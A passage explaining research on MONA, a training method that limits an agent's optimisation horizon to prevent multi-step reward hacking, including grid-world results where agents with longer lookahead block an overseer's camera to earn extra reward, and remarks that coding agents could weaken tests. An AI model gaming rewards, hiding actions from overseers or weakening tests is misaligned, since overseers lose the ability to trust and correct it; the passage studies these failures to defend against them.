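Distant rewards can still affect a step indirectly when $M$ is greater than 1. Suppose $M = 2$ in a three-step episode. The first step isn't trained on the third step's reward, but the second step is. The third reward therefore changes how the agent behaves in the second step, which changes the first step's return. Farquhar and colleagues find this interaction hard to predict, but think it is probably less harmful than optimising for the distant reward directly.

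A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance either. Lindner gave Filan an example with two paths, and their totals match those in a similar example in the paper.

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total with M = 1 | Total with M = 2 | Total with M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | +1 | −9 | +91 |
| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −1 | +9 | −91 |

An agent with $M = 1$ takes the upper path, which happens to be better. With $M = 2$ it switches to the lower path, and with $M = 3$ it switches back. A short-sighted agent can arrive at a long hack by accident in the same way, if preparing for the hack happens to earn reward early. Farquhar and colleagues therefore couldn't prove that a given horizon rules out all longer hacks, though they expect such accidents to be rare.

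### How far the camera agent could look ahead

The experiment compared different horizons in Camera Dropbox, the 4×4 grid world in which an agent can block a camera and then push two boxes into a hole instead of one. An episode lasted at most 50 moves. The agent gained 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points for every move that didn't put a box in. It chose its moves by value iteration rather than with a neural network. This procedure works backwards from later rewards to calculate the best move in each state, looking $M$ moves ahead.

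An agent that looked one move ahead behaved as intended under ideal approval, which was calculated from a policy that pushed in only one box. As its horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack needed fewer moves and eventually from all of them.

The researchers then added random noise to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. The agent now needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without hacking over a range of horizons, which Lindner recalled as something like 5 to 15 moves at one noise level. More noise narrowed this range by raising its lower limit, because the agent had to look further ahead to correct the overseer's mistakes. The upper limit hardly changed, because it depended on how many moves it took for the hack to increase the reward.

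In another version, approval was zero everywhere. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. This fits MONA's design, in which short-sighted optimisation is meant to prevent the hack and approval is meant to make the agent competent.

In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the number needed to block the camera varied from one to three. The more boxes the hack required, the further the agent could look ahead without hacking. The researchers interpret this as evidence that a developer can safely use larger steps when hacks are more complicated. In practice, the developer won't know how complicated the simplest hack is, so the researchers recommend a cautious estimate.

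Treating human error as random noise is optimistic. Lindner was surprised by how little the noise hurt, but expects systematic bias to be more of a problem, especially if an overseer's mistakes consistently favour preparation for hacks.

Heath also tried a horizon of four moves with learned approval and again saw no return to strong reward hacking. But these agents usually failed at the task too, so the result doesn't show that four moves would be safe for a competent agent.

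In these grid worlds, each move takes the agent at most one square, so $M$ is a reasonable measure of how much strategy the agent can use. If the agent could submit a list of 15 moves as one action, even $M = 1$ would cover a 15-move hack. A coding agent can pack many steps into one script, so limiting $M$ without limiting script size leaves much of the horizon under the agent's control.

### Choosing a step size

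Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to reduce the step size to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. Many environments have a natural starting point, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a website. They also say a step should be safely smaller than the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. However, the largest step that is safe to execute may be too small to judge well without more context. Showing the overseer the earlier steps helps, but doesn't reveal what the agent will do next.

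Lindner gave Filan a similar rule, that a step should be as large as possible without letting the model cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. He suggested estimating that size by working out what the model could do in a given time and testing how well overseers judge steps of different lengths. Better tools for overseers could make larger steps acceptable.

How much strategy fits inside one step also depends on the agent's capability. A weak model may need many calls to discover and exploit a flaw in a test, while a stronger one could do both in a single script the length of one of those calls. Farquhar and colleagues say that steps might be long for less capable agents, but that keeping them short enough for strongly superhuman agents may be a severe constraint "with uncertain size".

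With today's coding agents, a developer can make a step safer without making it shorter. If the test files and settings are read-only, the agent can still put a complete repair into one script but can't weaken the tests. This protects only against exploits the developer has anticipated, whereas MONA is meant to help with exploits that nobody has anticipated.
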